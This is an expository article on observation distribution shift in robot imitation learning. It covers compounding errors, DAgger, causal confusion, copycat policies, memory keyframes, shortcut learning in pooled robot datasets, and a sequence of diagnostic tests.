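# Observation distribution shift in imitation learning, and remedies other than more demonstrations

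## How a policy trained by imitation meets unfamiliar observations

In imitation learning, an engineer records an expert doing a task and fits a function that reproduces the expert's choices, rather than programming the behaviour by hand or leaving the machine to find it by trial and error. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle, recorded coarse camera images together with the steering angles, and trained a small neural network to steer from the images alone. Much of today's work on robot arms uses the same method with larger networks.

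A policy trained by imitation often fails on observations unlike those in its training data, and deployment tends to produce such observations. This mismatch between training and deployment is called observation distribution shift. It has more than one cause, and a remedy for one may not address another.

### Learning from demonstrations

Suppose an operator steers a robot arm by remote control to place a mug on a tray, say fifty times, while a computer records the sensor readings and the operator's command at each moment. Each recording is a demonstration. A policy is the function learned from these demonstrations, which maps observations to actions. The observation, o, includes images from a camera above the table and may also include images from a wrist camera, the joint angles, or a written instruction. The action, a, is a command, such as a small movement of the gripper. The policy gives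 action a the probability π(a | o) when the observation is o.

Behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning, fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. Given N recorded pairs of observation and action, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | o_i).

The loss is high wherever the policy assigns low probability to the operator's action. For continuous actions, such as gripper velocities, the usual loss is the squared distance ‖a_i − μ_θ(o_i)‖² between the operator's action and the predicted one, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The two losses lead to the same policy if π is a Gaussian of fixed width centered on μ_θ.

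Behaviour cloning trains a policy to bring its actions close to the expert's, on average, over the states that the expert visits (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023, *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*). If no operator ever knocked over a mug during the demonstrations, nothing in the loss constrains the policy's output for a mug lying on its side.

Ordinary supervised learning has the same limitation, but it usually causes little trouble. A program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next, so its designers can assume that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training inputs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption because the policy's actions help determine its later inputs. For example, if the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left,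 the next camera image shows it in that position.

The standard check on a trained model therefore loses much of its value in practice. A policy may predict the operator's movements almost perfectly in ten held-out demonstrations, but this only shows how it behaves while somebody else keeps it on course. For the photograph labeller, low error on held-out data implies low error in use. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that this doesn't hold for a policy controlling a robot, and practitioners have often seen large differences between the two errors.

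### Two formulas and three kinds of shift

Separating the physical situation from its appearance helps identify what has shifted. The task state, s, consists of the facts that determine the right action, which here are the positions of the mug, tray and gripper, and whether the gripper holds the mug. The observation, o, is what the sensors record of that state at a particular time. The same state gives one image at noon and another by lamplight, so each state has a distribution of possible observations, p(o | s). This distribution reflects variation in lighting, camera position and the pattern of the tablecloth.

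Let d_expert(s) be the share of time that the demonstrations spend in state s, and d_policy(s) the share of time that the robot spends in it when the policy is in control. The distributions of observations in training and in deployment are then

p_train(o) = ∫ p_train(o | s) d_expert(s) ds

p_test(o) = ∫ p_test(o | s) d_policy(s) ds.

Each integral has two factors, and either can differ between the two lines.

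A sensing shift is a difference in the first factor, so that the same task state now produces a different observation. For example, somebody swaps the white tablecloth for a checked one, or bumps the overhead camera, while the mug, tray and gripper stay where they were. The correct movement of the arm does not change. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines visual shift as a change that leaves the physics and the best policy, expressed in terms of the state, the same, so any failure is one of perception. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) uses the same model for imitation, with two systems that share their dynamics and differ only in how states produce observations.

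The second factor can differ for two reasons. In a layout shift, the objects or the robot start in positions that the demonstrations did not cover. For example, all fifty demonstrations began with the mug on the left half of the table, but now it starts at the far right edge. In a policy-induced shift, the mug starts in a familiar place, but the gripper closes slightly off centre and tips it, so the camera records a tilted mug that appears in no demonstration. The two shifts differ in whether an expert in the policy's place would face the same problem. The expert would also have to deal with a mug at the far right edge, but the mug is tilted only because the policy made a mistake.

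*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts differently. It covers the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, and lists five components that can change, including the starting states and the observation mechanism. It does not count the states reached through a learned policy as a shift, because no part of the world has changed. That rule is sensible for cataloguing changes in the world, but a robot that has just tipped over a mug still sees unfamiliar images, and a large part of the imitation learning literature concerns this case. The taxonomy also includes changes in the physics, such as a heavier mug or a more slippery tray. These alter d_policy too, but they make the old action wrong for the old state, which is more a problem of control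 than of observation.

An example from the same taxonomy, adapted here to the mug, shows why the formulas need s and why comparing the images alone can mislead. In the demonstrations, the mug stands to the left of the tray 70% of the time and to the right 30% of the time. In deployment, the proportions are reversed, and the camera also delivers a mirror image. The policy therefore still sees a mug on the left 70% of the time. If the scene is otherwise symmetrical, p_test(o) equals p_train(o), yet the arm reaches to the wrong side on every attempt because each image now corresponds to the opposite task state. As Wibowo and colleagues note, the change may become visible only once the agent acts and its movements come out mirrored.

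The kinds of shift also feed into each other. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that isolates purely visual changes, gives a compact way to see this. Average the policy over all the observations that a state can produce, and the result is a policy defined directly on states:

π_test(a | s) = ∫ π(a | o) p_test(o | s) do.

If the lighting changes, p_test(o | s) changes, and a network with the same weights acts as a different policy on the same states. That policy makes different errors, which lead to different states. If low sun through the window puts the predicted grasp a centimetre off and the gripper tips the mug, the sensing shift has also caused a policy-induced shift in the states the robot visits.

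Liu and Cao trained 20 agents to drive a simulated racing car, each in a different visual version of the track, until they all imitated the expert almost without error in their own versions. They then ran the agents, without further training, in a version that looked different. The agents' performance there correlated strongly with how much the network's internal encoding of the same state differed between the two versions. Imitation accuracy in the original version could not explain the differences in performance, because it was nearly perfect for all 20 agents.

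It is seldom clear from a failed attempt what caused it. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, discusses a gripper that closes without securing a cup. This may happen because the estimate of the cup's position is out of date, the grasp is unsuitable, or the movement came too late. One could add that the policy may have relied on a shortcut, such as the colour of the tablecloth, which happened to predict the operator's action but does not determine the right one.

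### How small errors add up

Policy-induced shift has the best-developed theory of the three, and a short calculation conveys most of it. Suppose that placing the mug takes 100 steps and that the policy picks a wrong action 1% of the time in states the demonstrations cover. If errors had no influence on later inputs, as in classifying photographs, the policy would average 100 × 0.01 = 1 wrong step per attempt. Suppose instead that the first error takes the robot permanently outside the states the demonstrations cover, and that every later step is wrong. Step t is then wrong if an error has occurred by that step, which has probability 1 − 0.99^t. Summing this over t = 1 to 100 gives an average of about 37 wrong steps per attempt.

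Under these assumptions, about 63% of attempts contain an error, and an attempt that goes wrong loses about 59 of its 100 steps on average. Results for other horizons and error rates follow.

| Steps | Error rate per step | Expected wrong steps, errors independent | Expected wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |

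With independent errors, doubling the length of the task doubles the damage. Without recovery, at the lower error rate, it nearly quadruples it. (At 1% the factor is closer to three, because so many attempts have already failed that there is less left to lose.)

This is the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell proved in general. Let T be the number of steps, J(π) the total cost of running policy π when each step costs between 0 and 1, π* the expert, and ε the policy's error rate on the expert's states. Then

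J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The reasoning resembles the calculation above. A first error can occur at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil at most T steps. For the mug task, T²ε is 100, which is the total number of steps, so the bound is uninformative at those numbers. It is useful for showing how fast the number of spoiled steps can grow with T. That rate cannot be improved without further assumptions, because in some problems the number does grow with T². One example, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), is a sequence prediction task in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the paper's formula for this task gives about 29 expected mistakes.

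The assumption that the policy never recovers from a mistake is harsh, and how serious the problem is for a real system depends largely on whether it holds. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which a single mistake can go on having consequences, rather than as the number of decisions. That horizon is short when a gripper drifts five millimetres and comes back, but long when the mug ends up on the floor. The timing of errors also matters. Belkhale and colleagues bound the gap between the policy's states and the expert's by a sum in which each step's deviation is weighted in proportion to the time remaining, so a clumsy approach to the mug adds more to the bound than an equally clumsy release.

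Behaviour cloning does well under some conditions. Spencer and colleagues distinguish cases by what the policy can represent and what the demonstrations cover. If the network can reproduce the expert exactly and there is enough data, ε goes to zero and no errors compound. They found that several popular research benchmarks were this easy, and that plain behaviour cloning solved them. If some error is unavoidable, but the expert visits every state the policy will visit at least 1/C times as often as the policy does, the extra cost is at most TCuε, where u is the largest increase in total cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. This bound grows with T rather than T², although C can be large. The extra cost can still grow with T² when the policy reaches states absent from the demonstrations, such as the tipped mug. The quadratic bound assumes discrete mistakes,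 and in some systems with continuous actions the error grows exponentially.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

If the trouble is that the demonstrations lack the states the policy reaches, one can go and collect them. That is the idea behind DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues published in 2011 as the first practical answer of general scope. The procedure starts with behaviour cloning on the expert's demonstrations and then repeats a loop:

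1. Run the current policy on the task and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of them.
3. Add these labelled states to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

In the mug task, when the arm comes in off centre, the operator labels that moment with a move back to the right. The robot does not execute this correction during the rollout (one attempt at the task with the policy acting), but the next policy is trained on it as an example of how to get out of that position. In early rounds, the expert may also control the robot at randomly chosen steps, so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time in states that a better one would never visit. After the last round, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

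In return, the guarantee improves. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant, with u as before and ε_N the error rate of the best single policy on the collected states. The growth is linear only if u stays small, which requires that the expert could have recovered easily from the policy's mistakes. No labelling scheme can ensure this when a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking a mug. ε_N also covers a wider and more difficult range of states than ε did, so a policy too simple to handle them all may have a higher error rate than it had on the demonstrations. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not offer, though Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it.

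The original experiments show this mechanism in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear function steered a kart from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Behaviour cloning fell several times per lap, and more laps from the human expert did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labels per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no example of standing right in front of a wall. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions and the policies learned to get out. Games are an easier setting than the real world,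 since a fall does no damage and the Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. However, Bagnell also describes a small real aircraft trained this way that flew between forest trees almost as well as its human pilot.

The main drawback is the demand on the expert's time. Santana notes that the expert has to be available throughout training, whereas behaviour cloning needs only a fixed set of recordings. Labelling is also unnatural, because the operator must keep giving quick, precise commands while the arm does something else, with no feedback on whether those commands would have worked. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. Handing control back and forth at random does not solve the problem because, as Belkhale and colleagues observe, the switching makes human control noisier. There is also a risk to equipment and objects, since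 an unfinished policy is controlling real hardware during training and will sometimes fail, for example by dropping a mug.

DAgger moves the training states towards d_policy but leaves p_train(o | s) as whatever the cameras recorded during the rollouts. If all the rollouts take place in the laboratory, the policy learns to recover from its mistakes under laboratory lighting. Covering a sensing shift would require rollouts in the new surroundings with an expert present, which is often impossible to arrange. Liu and Cao address this difficulty. They use DAgger in the simulated surroundings they know, but need a different method for those where they have only a small set of images and states and no expert.

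## Why policies rely on cues that fail outside the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning favours any rule that reproduces the operator's actions on the recorded observations. Often several rules do this equally well and differ noticeably only when the scene changes.

### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose the operator records 500 demonstrations in front of background A, with the mug always on the left of the table, and 500 in front of background B, with the mug always on the right. For simplicity, the policy only chooses whether to reach left or right. It could base that choice on the mug's position, or it could ignore the mug and use the background, reaching left for A and right for B.

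| | Mug on the left | Mug on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Background A | 500 demonstrations; both rules reach left | No demonstrations; the mug rule reaches right, the background rule left |
| Background B | No demonstrations; the mug rule reaches left, the background rule right | 500 demonstrations; both rules reach right |

Both rules reproduce every recorded action, so both have zero loss. If the operator occasionally reaches the wrong way, both incur the same loss for it. Another 10,000 demonstrations in the same two cells would still give the rules equal losses, and so would a validation set, because held-out demonstrations come from those cells too. Which rule the network learns then depends on which is easier to learn. A rule that uses the background, which fills most of the image, may well be easier to learn than one that uses the mug, which fills a small part of it.

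A single demonstration from an empty cell distinguishes the rules. With background A and the mug on the right, the operator reaches right, and only the background rule gets this wrong. But the policy could still learn to reach left only when the background is A *and* the mug is on the left. That rule fits all 1,001 demonstrations but fails in the other empty cell, so the operator needs examples from both cells. A single example also has little influence on training, because the background rule still fits the other 1,000 demonstrations and a large network can memorise the exception.

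*CUPID* (2025) includes a real-robot experiment close to this example. A robot arm had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with one background colour, and white usually went with horizontal pulls. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 test rollouts against white, often pulling horizontally and dropping the book on top. The method estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to success or failure in the rollouts. Removing the harmful ones, mainly horizontal pulls against white, raised success to 84%. Selecting demonstrations for the apparent quality of the motion barely helped, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent.

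The neglected input can also be the instruction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, and it receives a written instruction along with the images. Let H(ℓ | v) be the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once the policy has the image v. *APT* (2026) shows that if H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, then

L_full ≤ L_vision ≤ L_full + ε,

where L_full is the lowest achievable loss with both inputs and L_vision the lowest with images alone. If every training scene comes with only one instruction, ε is zero and reading the instruction does nothing to lower the loss. In line with this, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks, and all the VLAs it evaluated still performed well.

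A policy can also choose its movement from the instruction rather than from what it sees. In a two-by-two test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the red object was always at the bottom during training. When the test placed it at the top, the word "red" could still trigger a downward movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes this pattern as retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory and vision only adapts its execution.

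### More input, worse driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) argues that extra information can harm a policy, and illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking well because a driver who is braking usually continues for a while. A network can therefore learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light only comes on if the policy has already braked, so the policy doesn't react when a pedestrian steps out. If the dashboard is masked out, the same network has to use the pedestrian as its cue. The paper calls mistaking an effect of the expert's action for its cause "causal misidentification", though most later work uses the term "causal confusion".

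Wang and colleagues ran driving experiments in a near-photorealistic video game with two networks of the same design. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
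| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. The intervention and collision counts vary widely, but de Haan and colleagues reproduced the pattern under more controlled conditions. They added the previous action to the observation in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score as those that didn't, or never reached it. In Pong, the policy that saw the number had a lower validation loss but earned less reward.

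Their remedy is to test which inputs matter. They represent each observation as n features and train one network with random subsets of the features hidden, so that it can act under any of the 2ⁿ possible masks. They then run the policy under different masks and shift probability towards those that earn more reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of rollouts. Alternatively, they ask the expert how to act on observations where policies with different masks disagree. This worked in the control tasks but not in the Atari games.

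*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same search to the image features of a manipulation policy. In simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the other arm. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places on the table. The standard policy completed 89% of transfers with those cubes present and 23% with them removed. With the mask search, the figures were 96% and 82%. A random mask gave 48% with the cubes removed, so much of the improvement came from the search itself.

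Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious correlation, but that description fits the experiment only loosely. Extra cubes that never change cannot predict which action the expert takes, although a network may use them as landmarks to locate the arm or the red cube. Part of the drop may occur because the test images are unlike any in training. Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in the demonstrations gave 91% success, slightly more than the search, provided that scenes with few cubes were common enough. When those scenes were rare, success was as low as 34%. The search needs no new demonstrations, but it does need rollouts with a reward.

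### Copying the last action

In most of the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the misleading cue was the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this case the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). In a 100-step recording of a car that waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green, a policy that repeats the previous action is right at 98 of the 99 steps that have one. It is wrong only when the light changes, so on the road it would never pull away.

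A policy can learn to repeat the expert's previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover past actions from its input. Engineers can meet the second condition by accident. They often add past images because one image does not show how fast things are moving, but two successive images also reveal what the robot has just done. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that policies commonly learn to extract past actions even if the engineer never supplies them. Ordinary checks for overfitting will not detect this problem, because *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that training loss and validation loss are both low.

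Wen and colleagues therefore tested for it in rollouts. They trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's trajectories and once on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six simulated tasks, by a factor of eight in one. Some clones in the simulated cheetah task never started running, and across the tests, more predictable clones tended to earn less reward.

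One remedy adds an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy's encoder is trained to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of what predicts the current one, because the two are usually almost equal. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder benefits only from removing information about the previous action that the current action does not reveal. This method improved performance in several of the simulated tasks and needed only the recorded demonstrations.

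### Remembering events instead of frames

Some tasks require memory. A robot searching six drawers for a key has to know which ones it has already opened. *BPP* (Mark, Liang et al., 2026) studied such tasks with modern policies that predict an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, from each input. When these policies move from demonstrations to their own rollouts, long chunks offer some protection against this shift. In a simulated task in which the robot types a fixed seven-digit password, the error in recovering the number of buttons pressed so far from the policy's features was 7.2 times as high on the policy's own rollouts as on expert recordings for policies trained on chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high for chunks of 50. Predicting 50 actions and executing only the first 10 still worked much better than training on chunks of 10, so the benefit comes from what the network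 has to learn to predict long chunks, not from executing more actions without new observations.

Teaching the network the correct cue directly did not close the remaining gap. An added loss trained the image encoder to output the true number of buttons pressed. This improved accuracy on held-out expert recordings, but on the policy's own rollouts accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned a way of counting that worked only on expert-like histories. This is strong evidence that a better training target is not enough when the data lack the relevant histories.

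Mark and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is that demonstrations cover too few of the possible observation histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and a few failed grasps can make a history unlike any demonstration even when the state of the task is familiar. Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the policy the current image plus a few keyframes, such as the moment a drawer opened, so two histories that differ only in failed grasps give the policy nearly the same input. An off-the-shelf vision-language model checks the camera images for such events about once a second. Because its answers arrive several seconds late, training hides keyframes from the last three seconds.

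One study compared four policies on a real two-armed robot. Past-action prediction, an earlier remedy, adds a loss for reconstructing the actions already taken.

| Policy input | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 11.1% | 40% | 0% | 6.5% | 14.4% |
| Full history | 0% | 25% | 5% | 21% | 12.8% |
| History with past-action prediction | 0% | 35% | 40% | 52% | 31.8% |
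| Current image and keyframes (BPP) | 33.3% | 65% | 60% | 56% | 53.6% |

Policies given the full history did worse than policies given no history in two of the four tasks. In the marshmallow task, which requires putting two handfuls in a bowl, the full-history policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper. Past-action prediction helped where past movements reveal the state of the task, as in the puzzle, but not in the drawer search, where the arm pulls back the same way after finding an empty drawer as after a failed grasp.

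BPP needs someone to define the relevant events for each task, and its detector makes mistakes. Perfect keyframes would have raised success on mug replacement from 60% to 70%. *Workspace Models* (2026) argues that querying a large vision-language model during the rollout makes a policy slow to react, which matters most in fast-moving tasks. More data is an alternative, at least for mug replacement, where the full-history policy eventually matched BPP. Its performance dropped at first, probably because the first additional demonstrations added more varied behaviour than the policy could yet learn.

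### Shortcuts in pooled robot data

Pooling recordings from many laboratories can produce the same pattern as the two-by-two example at a much larger scale, even though nobody would deliberately collect such data. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a collection of more than a million robot episodes from separately recorded sub-datasets. In a simulated test, three policies trained on OXE were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three went to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in another.

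To measure how such a collection is put together, they turned the first image of each episode into a feature vector of length one, using pretrained vision networks. Two definitions follow, with x and y as feature vectors drawn at random and t as a constant that sets how close two images must be to count as similar:

diversity of sub-dataset D_i = 1 / E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)], with x and y both from D_i

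disparity = m(m − 1) / Σ_{i≠j} E[exp(−t‖x − y‖²)], with x from D_i, y from D_j and m sub-datasets.

A sub-dataset of identical images has a diversity of 1, the minimum. Disparity is high if images from different sub-datasets are far apart. The ratio of disparity to diversity measures fragmentation, the degree to which the collection consists of isolated clumps. The sub-datasets of OXE, even DROID, which was designed for variety, were several orders of magnitude less diverse than common image collections. Only 165 of about 182,000 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

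A short calculation connects these properties to shortcuts. Let u be a factor that determines the right action, such as the mug's position, and v one that doesn't, such as the background. Their normalised mutual information, 2I(u, v)/(H(u) + H(v)), is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of u or v, and within which u and v are independent, it equals

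4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each of the two, in bits. In the two-by-two example each half has one mug position and one background, so C = 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four backgrounds in each half, C = 8 and the result is 1/3. The unnormalised mutual information is still one bit, however, because the background still reveals which half an image comes from. Variety within each half makes the background a poorer substitute for the mug without making it irrelevant. Overlap between the halves can do that. If O measures how much of the data has values of u or v that occur in both halves, from 0 for none to 4 for all of it, the normalised figure is at most 1 − C/(C + 4 − O), which falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete.

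Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO with pairs of sub-datasets, each combining its own range of camera viewpoints with its own object positions and instructions. They then swapped the viewpoints and measured how often the policy succeeded. A human also scored, from 0 to 1, how far the policy carried out the task paired with that viewpoint in training. All three policies went from relying completely on the shortcut to succeeding in some trials when each range of viewpoints was widened or the two ranges were moved closer together. One of the three, π0, is a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets, so pretraining had not prevented it from learning the shortcut. The shortcut usually disappeared before the policy learned the task. More varied object positions helped the two policies that read instructions but not the one that used images alone.

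More varied demonstrations can also make a policy generalize worse. In one experiment, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint reduced success to zero when the viewpoints were swapped. The data had split into ten separate groups, each with a viewpoint that gave away the task.

One experiment fine-tuned π0 on a real arm using demonstrations of two objects, each filmed from a different camera position, and then tested two remedies. The first added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions. If these make up half the data, the normalised mutual information between object and viewpoint falls from 1 to 0.4. The second used an image-generation model to redraw every recording from the other camera position.

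| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added | 0 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoints redrawn | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Editing images to swap objects between them also lowered the shortcut score, from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. The smaller improvement in simulation came from deliberately simple editing.

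The study's advice on collecting data follows from these results. Within each sub-dataset, the relevant and irrelevant factors should vary independently of each other. Sub-datasets should overlap in the important factors, for example by all including some of the same objects. Factors that are hard to vary and not essential are better held fixed everywhere than left to differ between laboratories. If some differences are unavoidable, they should be larger in the relevant factors than in the irrelevant ones, because networks tend to pick up simple, high-variance patterns first. The controlled experiments support the main points well, though on a small scale. The study did not identify which cues policies trained on all of OXE use, or test the image edits on a collection of that size.

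Changing the model can also help. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the swapped-viewpoint test with a VLA that had no successes and a shortcut score of 0.73. They trained an encoder to produce the same description of a video clip after changes in viewpoint, background or image quality, then trained the policy to predict that description for the next few moments and base its actions partly on the prediction. Success rose to 0.58 and the shortcut score fell to 0.05. The encoder learned from artificially altered recordings, so the method is partly a change to the data.

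### A causal problem or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues explain these failures in causal terms. The previous state and action influence both the current observation and the expert's current action, which makes them a confounder, a common cause that produces a misleading correlation. Spencer and colleagues reject this diagnosis. In the experiments in question the policy could observe all the relevant variables, so there was no confounding in the technical sense. The expert's response to a state is the same whether the state arose naturally or an experimenter set it up:

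P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s).

With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, behaviour cloning would then learn the right rule. On this account, the failures are ordinary covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, which feedback makes worse. Some error remains because the data are limited or the network can't represent the expert exactly, and it concentrates where it does the most damage. For example, when the copycat wrongly keeps braking at the green light, that braking becomes the input that leads it to brake again.

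The disagreement matters little for the two-by-two example. Unlimited demonstrations in two cells still leave the other two empty, so under both accounts the policy fails and the remedy is to fill the empty cells. The disagreement matters in practice when the expert knew something that the policy cannot observe. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder of this kind causes failure even with infinite data.

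Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, illustrate this with a simple game. One of five buttons is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and presses it 90% of the time, otherwise choosing another at random. The learner doesn't know, but after each press a light indicates right or wrong, with 70% accuracy. Suppose the learner's first random press is button 3. If it was trained only on the expert's recordings, it treats its own press as if the expert had made it, and an expert is 36 times as likely to press button 3 when it is correct as when some other given button is (0.9 against 0.025). A "wrong" signal multiplies the odds for button 3 by only 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which leaves a net factor of about 15 in its favour. The learner therefore becomes more confident in button 3 with every failure and keeps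 pressing it. A learner trained on its own rollouts treats only the light as evidence, so it moves on to another button.

The right remedy depends on whether the policy can observe everything that matters. If it can, an engineer can keep the full input and add demonstrations that break the correlation, or use a simulator to reweight existing demonstrations towards the states the policy reaches, as Spencer and colleagues propose. In the mug-replacement task of Mark and colleagues, more demonstrations eventually closed the gap, which fits this account. If the expert used hidden information, more recordings of the same kind may never suffice. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that expert data can be useless for imitation when the hidden variable has no effect on how the world responds to actions and the learner knows neither the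 reward nor how that variable was distributed in the demonstrations. When information is hidden, the engineer has to add a sensor that reveals it, or let the policy act during training and learn from the consequences.

Swamy and colleagues go further and argue that such interaction is necessary to rule out copycat behaviour. They therefore doubt that remedies based on recordings alone, including the adversary of Wen and colleagues, will carry over reliably from simulation to real robots. BPP improved results on a real robot using recordings alone, but in its tasks the missing information had appeared on camera earlier, and the keyframes could restore it.

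## Testing which kind of shift a policy suffers from

An engineer can narrow down the cause of a failed rollout by changing one thing at a time. The order of the tests below matters because interpreting each result requires the earlier ones.

| Test | What differs from the demonstrations | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rollouts under the demonstrated conditions | The policy is in control | Policy-induced shift, or a policy that never learned the task |
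| 2. The same task states with a different camera position, light or background | How each state looks | Sensing shift |
| 3. The original scene with moved starting positions | Where the objects or the arm start | Layout shift |
| 4. Comparison with an expert on the states the policy reaches | The states on which the expert gives its answer | Policy-induced shift |
| 5. The same kind of policy trained on the true task state, in a simulator | The input contains no images | Layout or policy-induced shift, since perception plays no part |

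### Running the tests

For the first test, the engineer puts the mug where it stood in the demonstrations, leaves the lamps and cameras alone, and runs the policy. If the policy predicted held-out demonstrations well but now knocks the mug over, the cause cannot be appearance or layout, though it might be the hardware. The engineer can check this easily by replaying the recorded commands from a successful demonstration. If the arm no longer follows the recorded path, something in the robot has changed. A policy that passes the first test may still rely on shortcuts, since they all still work under these conditions.

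The second test keeps the starting positions and changes one aspect of the scene's appearance. A drop in success indicates a sensing shift, although some of the failures will also involve policy-induced shift. To separate the two shifts, the engineer can show the policy a single motionless scene under the old and the new lighting and compare the predicted actions before the arm has moved. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the arm's reported position. They corrupted the reported position at the first step, when the camera images were still identical, so any change in the action had to come from the corruption. For π0.5, a successor of π0, the action changed no more than it does between two random samples.

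The engineer should also check that the objects the task requires are still visible in the changed scene. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations under every moved camera and found that in 5% of the camera episodes, a required object was almost never in view. A failure in one of those episodes is not evidence of a flaw in the policy. But OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, fell to 23% success on one group of tasks with a moved camera even though every required object stayed visible.

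In the third test, the engineer restores the original lighting and cameras, then varies the mug's position and the arm's starting pose separately. Extra objects belong in the second test, since adding them leaves the mug, tray and gripper where they were. A failure from a new starting position is still ambiguous, because the policy may fail to locate the mug, or it may locate the mug but lack the actions to reach it.

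The fourth test needs an expert that can choose an action in any state. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* used a rule-based controller, which can do this because it reads the internal state of the driving simulator, CARLA. The study compared ordinary behaviour cloning from image histories with a version that gave extra weight to moments when the expert's action changed. It let each policy drive and computed the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's in the states the policy reached.

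| Error on the policy's own rollouts | Ordinary cloning | Extra weight on changes |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed included in the input | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Speed withheld | 0.40 | 0.16 |

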